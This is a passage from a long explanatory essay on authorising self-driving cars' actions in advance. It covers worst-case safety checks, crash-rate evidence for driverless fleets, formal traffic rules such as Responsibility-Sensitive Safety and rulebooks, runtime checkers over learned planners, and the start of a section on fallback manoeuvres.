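If the answer to any of these questions is no, the vehicle must not carry out the action as proposed. Each decision leaves a record of the proposed action, the evidence, the limits in force and the outcome.

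Or gives a cautious version of the check in mathematical form. Write each limit as a number c that is zero or less when the vehicle respects it. Then find the worst value that c could take:

q(a) = the largest c(a, s), over every limit c and every plausible state s of the surroundings

The check authorises an action a only if q(a) ≤ 0. Suppose a car plans to continue at 50 km/h towards a stationary object that its sensors measure as 20 m away, and it needs 17 m to stop. In this example, q(a) is the stopping distance minus the shortest distance the object could be from the car. If the measurement is exact, q(a) = 17 − 20 = −3, and the plan passes. If the measurement could be wrong by 4 m, the object might be only 16 m away, so q(a) = 17 − 16 = +1. The plan then fails, and the car has to slow down now.

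The wider the range of states the check treats as plausible, the more often it blocks actions that would have been safe, and a car that allowed for every possibility would hardly move.

Or defines a silent failure as an authorised action that actually breaks a limit, or that rests on evidence too weak to justify it. Under the second criterion, a car that crosses a junction with a blocked camera has failed even if it meets nobody and the crash statistics record an uneventful trip.

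### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for pre-authorisation rests on four premises:

1. A car's choices come too fast for a person to approve each one.
2. Waiting for approval is itself an action, and it can endanger or obstruct other people.
3. People who approve a routine stream of requests stop judging them.
4. Authorities can judge driving as a class of actions, by its results.

If all four premises hold, people should approve the limits and the system, and leave individual choices to the car. The first three explain why approval in the moment works badly, but someone could accept them and still conclude that cars should not drive themselves at all. The fourth has to rule out that conclusion, so the argument depends mostly on the evidence for that premise.

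### Can a person approve choices fast enough?

A planner that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour. A person who took one second to approve each plan would need ten hours for every hour of driving.

One objection to authorising the car in advance is that most of its plans barely differ from the one before, so a person could approve the few choices that matter. This can work under Regulation 171, which lets a driver confirm a lane change without checking the hundreds of small steering corrections that carry it out.

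But a lane change is often optional. If the driver is slow to answer, the car stays in its lane and loses a little time. Braking for a pedestrian cannot wait, because the car would travel too far while a person looks up and works out what is happening. The regulation reflects this difference by requiring confirmation only for certain movements out of the lane and leaving braking and ordinary steering to the system, even with a driver in the seat.

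A person therefore cannot approve urgent choices in time, but could approve slower ones. For example, a driverless car stopped behind an unfamiliar obstacle can ask a remote assistant for advice. What happens while it waits often determines whether it should ask.

### Waiting for permission can cause harm

A manoeuvre can become unsafe while a person decides whether to approve it. If a driver takes 3 seconds to confirm a lane change, a vehicle approaching in the next lane 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster comes 30 m closer. This is one reason Regulation 171 requires a second check after the driver confirms.

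A car that waits for human approval can also hold up traffic. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo later said that requests surged, staff fell behind, and the delays added to congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, so most crossings did not cause this problem. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which amounts to authorising more of those crossings in advance.

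A self-driving car's inaction needs limits and a justification, just as its actions do. Stopping is often right on a quiet street at low speed, because blocked traffic eventually clears, while an injury from a collision may be permanent. But a stationary car can cause a collision on a motorway, and on any street it can block an ambulance.

### Approval becomes a habit

If a car proposes 20 lane changes an hour and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the driver faces a dangerous one about every 500 hours. A driver who accepts every proposal without looking makes the right choice 99.99% of the time and gets little feedback to encourage more care. A more reliable car makes this problem worse, because the driver sees fewer mistakes.

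UNECE accepts the same reasoning in its warning about overreliance, which says that the better a system is, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they supervise it. A later section covers the experiments on drivers who supervise automation.

Tesla offers some evidence on the other side. *Article 39*, a Tesla web page supporting its application for exemptions from European rules, reports on 513 million lane changes by FSD Supervised in North America. The car had warned the driver about inattention in the 7 seconds before only 2.5% of them, which Tesla takes as a sign of high attentiveness. The figures are the company's own, and 2.5% of 513 million is still nearly 13 million lane changes. A lack of warnings shows only that the monitoring system detected no problem, and a camera can miss a driver whose mind has wandered.

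Habit makes a person's veto less reliable, just as it does their approval. ETSC and the developers of driverless cars agree that people supervise capable machines badly, but they draw different conclusions. ETSC concludes that a supervised car should do less, while the developers conclude that the car should do everything, without relying on a supervisor. Inattention is a reason not to have a person supervise a capable car, but it doesn't by itself show which of these alternatives is better.

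The officials and engineers who approve limits can also fall into habits. Unlike a driver with a second to respond, they can take months, study records of many trips and ask other people to check their work. But if they approve a bad rule, it can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas a distracted driver approves a single bad lane change.

### What the crash record shows

Authorities already authorise human driving decisions as a class. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the state then lets that person make millions of decisions unsupervised. A driverless fleet lacks a teenager's general understanding of the world, but it produces a much longer driving record for authorities to judge.

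The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of that record is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, takes its crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government and its mileage from Waymo. Its human benchmark uses crash data adjusted to match Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types.

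Insurance claims are a partly separate source of evidence. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims for autonomous and human-driven vehicles. Their human benchmark drew on more than 500,000 claims.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), at the University of Central Florida, had no such link to Waymo. In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, published in *Nature Communications*, they compared the circumstances of crashes. They did not know how far the vehicles had driven, so they reported odds rather than crashes per mile.

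| Study | Data | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million driverless miles, to January 2025 | Human crash rates in the same areas | 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians; 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million driverless miles | Claims against human drivers in the same areas | 9 property claims against 78 expected; 2 injury claims against 26 expected |
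| Abdel-Aty and Ding | 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles | 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles | Lower odds in most circumstances; 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher when turning |

Differences as large as Waymo's are unlikely to be due to chance. For junction crashes with injuries, Kusano and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 99% for the reduction. Waymo had only two injury claims, but even if the true average for that distance were as high as seven, it would be little more than a quarter of the expected 26. Newer cars do not explain the gap either. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, many of which have automatic braking, and still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

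Waymo's involvement in both mileage-based studies is a reason for caution, though the company would find it hard to hide serious crashes because police, insurers and federal regulators may all have records of them. Choosing the human benchmark leaves more room for judgement, because people do not report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. A high estimate makes self-driving cars look safer by comparison. This is less of a problem for serious injuries, which usually reach official records.

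Abdel-Aty and Ding pooled data from many developers, covering test vehicles with safety drivers and driver-assistance systems, and crashes from as early as 2016, so their results do not contradict Waymo's. But they show how a good average can hide weakness in particular conditions. An authority deciding what to authorise in advance could therefore allow a system in daylight but not at dusk.

The record also covers only the software and roads used during the study period. The 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of the total Waymo had reported by June 2026, and the company has since changed its software. It opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the study period. The published comparison therefore supports authorising the cars to drive themselves on city streets, but gives almost no support for authorising them to do so on freeways.

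Results from supervised cars cannot fill such gaps. Tesla reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes than in its manually driven cars with active safety features, but a person was supervising the system. The figure therefore measures how the car and driver perform together, and either might do worse alone.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure, because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had exactly the same rate, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death would be:

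P(no deaths) = e^(−λn), where λ = 1.2 / 100,000,000

To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet beats the human rate, that chance must fall to 5%. Solving for n gives:

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.000000012 ≈ 250 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, used this method in *Driving to Safety*. With a slightly lower death rate of 1.09, they arrived at 275 million miles. Each death during the test raises the requirement:

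| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles by June 2026 would be enough to pass the first line of the table if no one had died. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Nobody suggests that the Waymo caused the crash. If researchers leave this death out, they must also leave out of the human rate any deaths in which a driver merely happened to be present. If they count it, they need the rate at which individual vehicles become involved in fatal crashes, because the usual national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

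The national figure also covers rural roads and motorways as well as city streets, and includes drunk drivers. A taxi fleet that stays in cities should be judged against a benchmark for cities. If that benchmark were half the national rate, the fleet would need to drive twice as many miles to show that it met it.

Researchers need fewer miles of driving to draw conclusions about more common outcomes. For an outcome 100 times as frequent as death, they need one hundredth of the miles, or 2.5 million without an occurrence, so they can already reach firm conclusions about injuries and airbag deployments. Those results make a lower death rate more plausible, because crashes that injure people and crashes that kill them share many causes. They do not prove it, because a system could avoid ordinary crashes and still have a rare, severe fault.

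### What crash rates leave out

Judging driving by its results works only if someone measures the right results. A crash rate doesn't count the times a driverless car blocks a junction for ten minutes, drives through a work crew's cones without touching anyone, or makes a cyclist swerve. It also leaves out a crash that another driver has while avoiding the car, if no report links that crash to the car.

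The November 2026 freeway ban followed encounters on US Route 101 in which Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. People were working on the road, but a regulator who looked only at crash rates would have found no reason to act. Such near misses may reveal a fault before it injures anyone, so authorities have a reason to record them even though they are harder to define and count than crashes.

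A lower average risk also does not settle who bears the risk that remains. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but nearby pedestrians do not choose to share the road with it. Defenders of pre-authorisation can answer that pedestrians never chose the human drivers around them either, and that the state licenses both drivers and driverless cars on their behalf. This answer is stronger where crash data show a benefit for people outside the car, as Kusano and colleagues' pedestrian figures do, and weaker for harms that nobody counts.

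### Can anyone authorise what nobody foresaw?

A car may meet a situation that appears in no crash record and that nobody imagined when setting its limits in advance. It is hard to see how anyone can have authorised its response to such an event.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that better technology will not remove this difficulty. Some events cannot be prepared for or prevented, and some can be understood only afterwards. An automated system in a new situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They would have people set the strategy in such a crisis, though they acknowledge that people also judge badly when stressed and overloaded with information. Their subject is infrastructure, where a crisis can last for days, whereas a car may have 2 seconds to respond.

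People can approve in advance how a car should respond when it is uncertain. Engineers need not foresee a sofa or a parade float in the road to require that a car never drive into space it cannot confirm is clear. They can also require it to slow down when its estimates become unreliable, and to stop if it cannot continue within its limits. These rules cover any number of unforeseen events because they depend on what the car can confirm and do not require it to recognise the event.

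This reply only works if the car notices that something is wrong. In the silent failures Or describes, the car doesn't notice, so the default never begins. This happened when Waymo's software failed to recognise lane closures.

Stopping by default can also be the wrong response. It is dangerous on a level crossing, and a power cut can bring dozens of cars to a halt at the same time. People therefore have to decide in advance where the car may stop, how far it may continue to get there, and what it should do when every available place is bad.

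## How are safety rules written so that the car can check them?

A car can apply limits that people approved in advance only if a program can evaluate them. Much driving law is not written that way. Britain's safety principles for self-driving vehicles, for example, refer to a "careful and competent" human driver. A driving examiner can judge whether someone fits that description, but a program can only test quantities that the car measures or estimates, such as distances, speeds and the colour of a traffic light.

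### Turning a legal phrase into a condition

Some driving rules are already close to testable. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the junction rules of Britain's Highway Code into logic. Under rule 171, a driver must stop behind the line at a stop sign, and a program can check this from the car's position and speed. The driver must then wait for a safe gap in the traffic, which a program cannot check until someone decides how large a safe gap is.

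Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, had to choose numbers for many vague terms in the German rules for dual carriageways. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicles. Courts had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and the researchers applied it to cars because they found no other figure. The law also relaxes some lane rules in dense traffic without defining density, so they counted traffic as dense when a vehicle had at least eight others within 20 m. Another team could reasonably choose different numbers, which could make the same manoeuvre legal under one version and illegal under the other.

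A formula can also simplify a rule in ways that affect driving. The Highway Code asks drivers to leave more space in bad conditions. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) implements this by multiplying a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. Fog on a wet road therefore adds no more distance than the worse of the two would alone.

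The ITF recommends that authorities establish machine-readable traffic rules, so that each developer would not have to translate the rules itself. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach in UNECE's guidelines, which model how a "competent and careful" driver would respond when, for example, another vehicle cuts in. Assessors can compare an automated vehicle with the model, using measures such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead. This works for a few well-defined emergencies, but a car also needs conditions it can test at every moment of a trip.

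### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such conditions from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent every nearby vehicle from hitting it. Reasonable care therefore means preparing for a plausible worst case, which RSS defines numerically.

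The model formalises five pieces of common sense:

- Do not hit the vehicle in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not force your way through just because you have priority.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Mobileye's engineers wanted a formal model partly because proving safety through test driving would take too long. They estimated that proving their target of one death per billion hours of driving would require about 30 billion miles.

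The rule about the vehicle in front gives the clearest example of the method. Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. The formula uses these symbols:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the most the front car is assumed to brake.

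In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then brakes at only b_min and covers another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min). To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

d_min = [v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)]₊

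The result can be negative when the front car is much faster, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Comparing the cars' final positions is enough because, with b_min below b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m

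At this speed, 40 m is a gap of two seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The value of b_min is both an assumption and a commitment. A car that uses 6 m/s² may follow at 22 m, but it must brake at 6 m/s² or harder if the gap becomes too short.

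### What RSS requires when the gap is too short

RSS defines a gap below d_min as dangerous, even if a crash is not imminent, and requires a "proper response" from the rear car. During the response time ρ, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not move off until the gap is safe.

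A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds in this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this step by step, showing that each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and that the response ends the period without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for motion along the lane. It also converted the verified model into Python code, which researchers can use to compare simulated cars with the rule.

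RSS also sets a safe distance for sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it, and the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, they have to stop moving towards each other sideways. If one is behind the other and gets too close, the rear car has to brake.

A car works out its response to each other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation fast enough to run while driving. The responses never contradict each other on a road where all lanes have the same shape, but they can at junctions and merges, so the model adds right-of-way rules there.

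If another driver does not respond properly, for example by continuing to drift towards an automated vehicle, the automated vehicle must brake or steer away when it can do so legally. An evasive manoeuvre is legal in RSS only if the vehicle still responds as required to every other road user. For example, it may not avoid a lorry by swerving into the path of a motorcycle.

### Which assumptions may a car make about others?

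RSS depends on assumptions about other people, such as how hard the driver ahead might brake. Developers could make these assumptions so favourable that their cars rarely had to slow down. IEEE, the engineering association, addresses this in standard 2846, published in 2022. For a set of scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' behaviour that a safety model has to consider. It does not require developers to use RSS or any other model.

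An amendment from May 2026, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user, according to IEEE (2026). A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives developers guidance on choosing and validating values for the assumptions. The eight voting members of the working group include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and NVIDIA, so the companies that will apply the standard also help write it. Regulators sometimes attend as observers.

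According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A developer could make every required assumption about pedestrians and still build a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

A car can check its following distance at a single moment, but many traffic rules concern the order of events. For example, a car must stop before it enters a junction and must not accelerate while another vehicle overtakes it. Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

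Esterle and colleagues put every rule in one form:

always (premise → conclusion)

The premise describes when the rule applies, and the conclusion describes what the car must then do. Their rule for changing lanes is:

always (the car crosses a lane boundary → it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind)

Their rule for a car that someone is overtaking is:

always (another vehicle is to its left and within 3 m → the car does not accelerate by more than 0.5 m/s²)

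A rule's exceptions go into its premise, the part that states when the rule applies. For example, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic or in an acceleration lane, so its premise excludes both. "Passing" is defined as a sequence in which the car stays behind another vehicle until it is alongside, then stays alongside until it is in front.

*No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) applies the same method to traffic lights. Under its rule, a car commits a violation if the light is not green when the car reaches the stop line and is still not green once the car has crossed.

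Writing traffic law as rules a car can check can expose contradictions. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. Where a lane ends, however, drivers in the continuing lane must alternate with those merging from the ending lane. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make the second rule an exception to the first. Human drivers can settle the matter with a wave of the hand, but a car's program must specify which rule applies.

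The researchers also checked recordings of human drivers at a German and a Chinese merge against their rules. About a quarter of lane changes left too little space to the vehicle behind. The German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time, and the Chinese drivers about 4%. Although these figures depend on the researchers' thresholds, including a reaction time of 1 s, they show that a car that strictly obeyed the formal rules would drive more cautiously than the people around it.

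A yes-or-no check is also too coarse for a car that has to choose between imperfect plans. Exceeding a speed limit by 1 km/h for a moment is a smaller breach than exceeding it by 30 km/h for a minute. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that some temporal logics can measure how fully a car complies, as well as detect violations.

### Ranking the rules when they conflict

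Rules conflict on ordinary streets as well as in emergencies. If a lorry is unloading in a narrow road, a car may have to either wait behind it indefinitely or cross a solid line to get past. If the software treats both "make progress" and "never cross a solid line" as absolute, no plan satisfies both.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, for writing rules that a car can check. Each rule gives a plan a score, which is zero if the plan complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. The developers then rank the rules. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. This means that doing better on a low-ranked rule, even by a large margin, can't make up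 for violating a high-ranked one.

One of their examples has four ways to deal with an obstacle in the lane. Here the boundary of the lane is a solid line, and a 1 means that the plan violates the rule:

| Plan | Gets stuck | Crosses the line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
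| D: cross the line and swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest in this example, so plan A is the worst. A preference for short routes ranks lowest, so plan C beats plan D. The choice between B and C depends on how the two middle rules are ranked. The car squeezes past the obstacle if staying inside the line outranks keeping clear of the obstacle, and crosses the line if clearance ranks higher. Developers may also leave the two rules unranked, and the rulebook then permits either plan.

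If the lorry fills the lane, plan B is no longer possible. Under the rulebook, the car then crosses the line if there is no oncoming traffic, because the rule against collisions ranks higher still. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) instead ranks its rules against crossing lane lines above its rule about keeping moving, and in one of its scenarios the car stops rather than changing lanes. Both programs follow their rules correctly, so the ranking itself needs approval in advance. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set it after a public debate.

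Suryana and colleagues put a similar case to 18 specialists from universities and industry. A car is behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, solid double lines forbid crossing, and the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first but were willing to relax strict compliance with the law when the context justified it. Their answers suggest that many people in the field would accept a cautious crossing. The crossing would still be illegal, however, and a fleet that adopted such an exception would apply it thousands of times a day.

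A strict ranking can also have harsh results. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car cannot stop in time and must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That seems right when the alternative is a head-on crash, but the same ranking would also make a car accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a light bump that was its own.

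Longer rulebooks are harder to complete. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with numerical thresholds. Avoiding other vehicles is at level 9, traffic lights at level 7, and limits on jerky movement at level 1. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that can never register a violation, so a car that never used its indicators could still pass both.

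The right ranking may also change with the situation. In an example from *ScenicRules* (2026), an ambulance on duty may drive against traffic because progress temporarily outranks the rules of the road. *ScenicRules* also adjusts rankings to match people's judgements of which recorded trajectories are better.

### A simple checker over a complex planner

Rules in this form can guide the planner, but they are more useful for safety in a separate runtime monitor, or checker. The checker accepts the trajectory from a learned planner, replaces it with a safer one, or stops the car. It can be much simpler than the planner because judging whether a plan leaves enough space is easier than finding a good route through traffic. Engineers can test a short program with explicit rules far more thoroughly than a network with millions of parameters. They can also keep the same checker when they retrain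 the planner.

Different checkers detect different problems. RSS checks distances against a formula. Other monitors predict how surrounding vehicles will move, or detect camera images that differ from the planner's training data. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a vision-language-action model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in its written reasoning. This would catch a model that writes "slow down and yield" but plans to accelerate. A model that misinterprets the scene can still pass, because its reasoning and trajectory may contain the same mistake.

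A checker also has to look ahead, because a plan that is safe for the next half-second may lead to a position from which no safe plan remains. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts the car's state over a series of future steps. If any of those states is unsafe, it rejects the command and has the car keep its lane and slow down. It also rejects commands that would make it impossible to finish the trip.

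### What happens after the checker rejects a plan?

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system from four American universities, shows the sequence in detail:

1. The planner proposes several trajectories.
2. A separate detection module builds its own picture of the scene. It compares camera and lidar data to find objects that the planner may have missed and to remove false detections.
3. The checker scores each trajectory for collisions, position on the road, time to collision, lane keeping and progress.
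4. If any trajectory passes, the car follows the one that the planner ranks highest.
5. If none passes, a vision-language model chooses a type of manoeuvre from a fixed list, which includes braking, creeping forward, going around an obstacle and reversing.
6. Ordinary software calculates a trajectory for that manoeuvre, and the checker tests it by the same criteria as before.
7. If it fails, the model receives the reason and tries again with different values or a different manoeuvre.
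8. If no manoeuvre passes, the car stops.

The language model cannot send a command to the car without the checker's approval. The model takes on the order of seconds to make each decision, so this kind of recovery suits a car that has already slowed or is stuck behind an obstacle.

A rejected plan therefore does not usually lead to a human takeover. The system first looks for another plan. If it runs out of options, the car stops, and a person gets involved only if the stopped car needs help. The next section covers how and where the car should stop.

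### How well do checkers work?

*AutoAgent0* includes tests on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with rare and difficult events, such as unexpected obstacles and animals on the road. The researchers began with SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, and added one component at a time without retraining the planner.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
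| With the checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the checker and separate detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker alone removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes. The checker could only replace a dangerous plan with cautious braking, so some trips that would have ended in a crash ended in a standstill. Better detection reduced collisions and increased the number of completed routes. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destination, but they almost tripled the collisions compared with braking, because moving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

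The researchers also compared their system with simpler monitors on 160 of the routes. The planner alone completed 63.8% of them. Adding a monitor that braked whenever the car broke an RSS safe distance lowered completion to 55.6%, though it raised the overall driving score slightly, from 66.7 to 69.5. Adding one that slowed the car whenever the planner seemed uncertain lowered completion to 46.3%. The full *AutoAgent0* system completed 83.8%.

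This comparison does not test RSS fairly. The designers of a rival system built the RSS version and ran each route only once, and the routes were unusually hard. Their RSS monitor could only request braking, whereas the original model also requires evasive steering where possible. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a checker that can only reject plans tends to leave a weak planner stuck.

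Better planners gain less from supervision. BridgeDrive, which completed 85.0% of routes by itself, reached 90.3% with the full system, while the weaker UniAD went from 32.0% to 69.0%. On another benchmark, NavSafe-∞, the full system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. All these tests took place in simulation. Companies with driverless fleets do not publish comparable figures for their own checkers.

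### Three ways to break a safety rule

A car can end up outside its safety rules in three ways, and only some of them set off a response.

| What goes wrong | Example | What notices it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes a bad plan | A turn across a cyclist's path | The checker, before the car acts | Another plan, or a stop |
| Another road user creates the danger | A driver cuts in too close | The ADS, as the gap shrinks | Braking or an evasive manoeuvre |
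| The car does not recognise the breach | The car enters a closed lane that it treats as open | Nothing on board | The car drives on |

A bad plan that the checker catches causes no harm, and people outside the car may never know about it. Engineers can learn from it if the car records the rejection. For example, a sudden rise in rejections after a software update would suggest that the new planner is worse, even if the car has had no crashes.

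When another driver creates the danger, the automated car is not at fault but still has to act. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead of an automated car at the same speed. With the values in the first RSS example, the safe distance is 40 m, so the gap is 25 m too short. The automated car has 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the other car keeps its speed, the gap is safe again after about 1.1 s of braking, when the automated car has slowed to about 15.6 m/s and the gap has grown to just over 17 m. The required distance shrinks much faster than the gap grows, because the automated car is now slower than the one in front. Nobody needs to take over, and a person would hardly have had time to.

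An unrecognised breach is the most dangerous of the three for any design that relies on takeover. The checker approves any plan that is safe according to the car's model of its surroundings, so nothing prompts a takeover or a stop. Waymo's failures at construction zones and around school buses, covered in a later section, show that a car can break an important rule while driving smoothly.

Adding more checks does not help if they all rely on the same faulty information. In Or's warehouse robot example, a check on the instruction finds nothing harmful, and the motor controller may accept the speed because it relies on the same outdated map as the planner. *Physical AI* adds that a shared fault in the sensors or the timing can cause both the check and the fallback to fail. A car that has not detected an obstacle may also plan to stop in front of it.

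Separate detection reduces this problem. In the *AutoAgent0* tests, it halved the collisions that remained with the checker in place. Without it, someone outside the system has to notice the breach, such as a passenger, a police officer, or a remote employee who happens to be watching.

### Objections to formal safety rules, and the replies

Critics of RSS question the braking values first. The proof holds only if the car ahead never brakes harder than b_max, and the following car cannot determine what brakes and tyres the other has. In the first example, with a gap of 40.4 m, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 and the rear car does no better than its own worst case, the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that real driving conditions vary so widely that a car would struggle to guarantee safety and still move freely.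 For example, a car that brakes well on dry tarmac may brake very poorly on ice.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values involve a compromise. They want regulators to set them, with different values for wet or icy roads, so that society decides how much risk is reasonable. The values would then be public and the same for every company, which is better than each developer choosing them privately, but the car would still have to determine whether the road ahead is icy. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* considers separate values for narrow sets of conditions, but the car may then pick the wrong set.

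Perception errors are a more serious weakness because no choice of parameters can correct them. A safe distance to a pedestrian is useless if the car has not detected her. In *AutoAgent0*, perfect knowledge of the scene raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3% with no change to the rules. Mobileye's answer to perception errors is to use at least two independent sensing systems. If each misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same object only once in 100 million. But errors are often related, since heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time.

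Formal rules can also make a car too cautious. At 72 km/h in busy traffic, other drivers are likely to move into a 40 m gap, and each one who does puts the car in breach of the rule again and makes it brake. The designers of RSS anticipated this and rejected, for example, a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed, because it would block traffic in most places. A developer can also shorten the gap by committing the car to brake harder, as the 22 m example shows, but harder braking is uncomfortable for passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react.

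Many driving customs are not written into law. Drivers edge forward to show they intend to merge, or let one car turn before the oncoming traffic moves off. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads RSS as a duty to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and says the boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts. The same parameter values could therefore make a car seem timid in one city and rude in another.

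Censi and colleagues reply that developers can add local rules below a fixed set of safety rules, and learn details from local drivers, such as the usual clearance. They argue that a car can adapt this way without becoming less safe, because the safety rules always rank higher. This is convincing for comfort and style, but less so for customs that affect safety, such as following distance. If a car learned its following distance from the German drivers in Esterle and colleagues' recordings, it would be too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time. A safety rule could prevent this, but the car would then again keep a larger gap than the drivers around it.

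## What does the car do when it can no longer drive safely?

If a self-driving car cannot continue and nobody takes over, its last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre. Choosing where to stop and deciding what should happen to the car afterwards are usually harder than braking to a halt.

### What triggers a fallback

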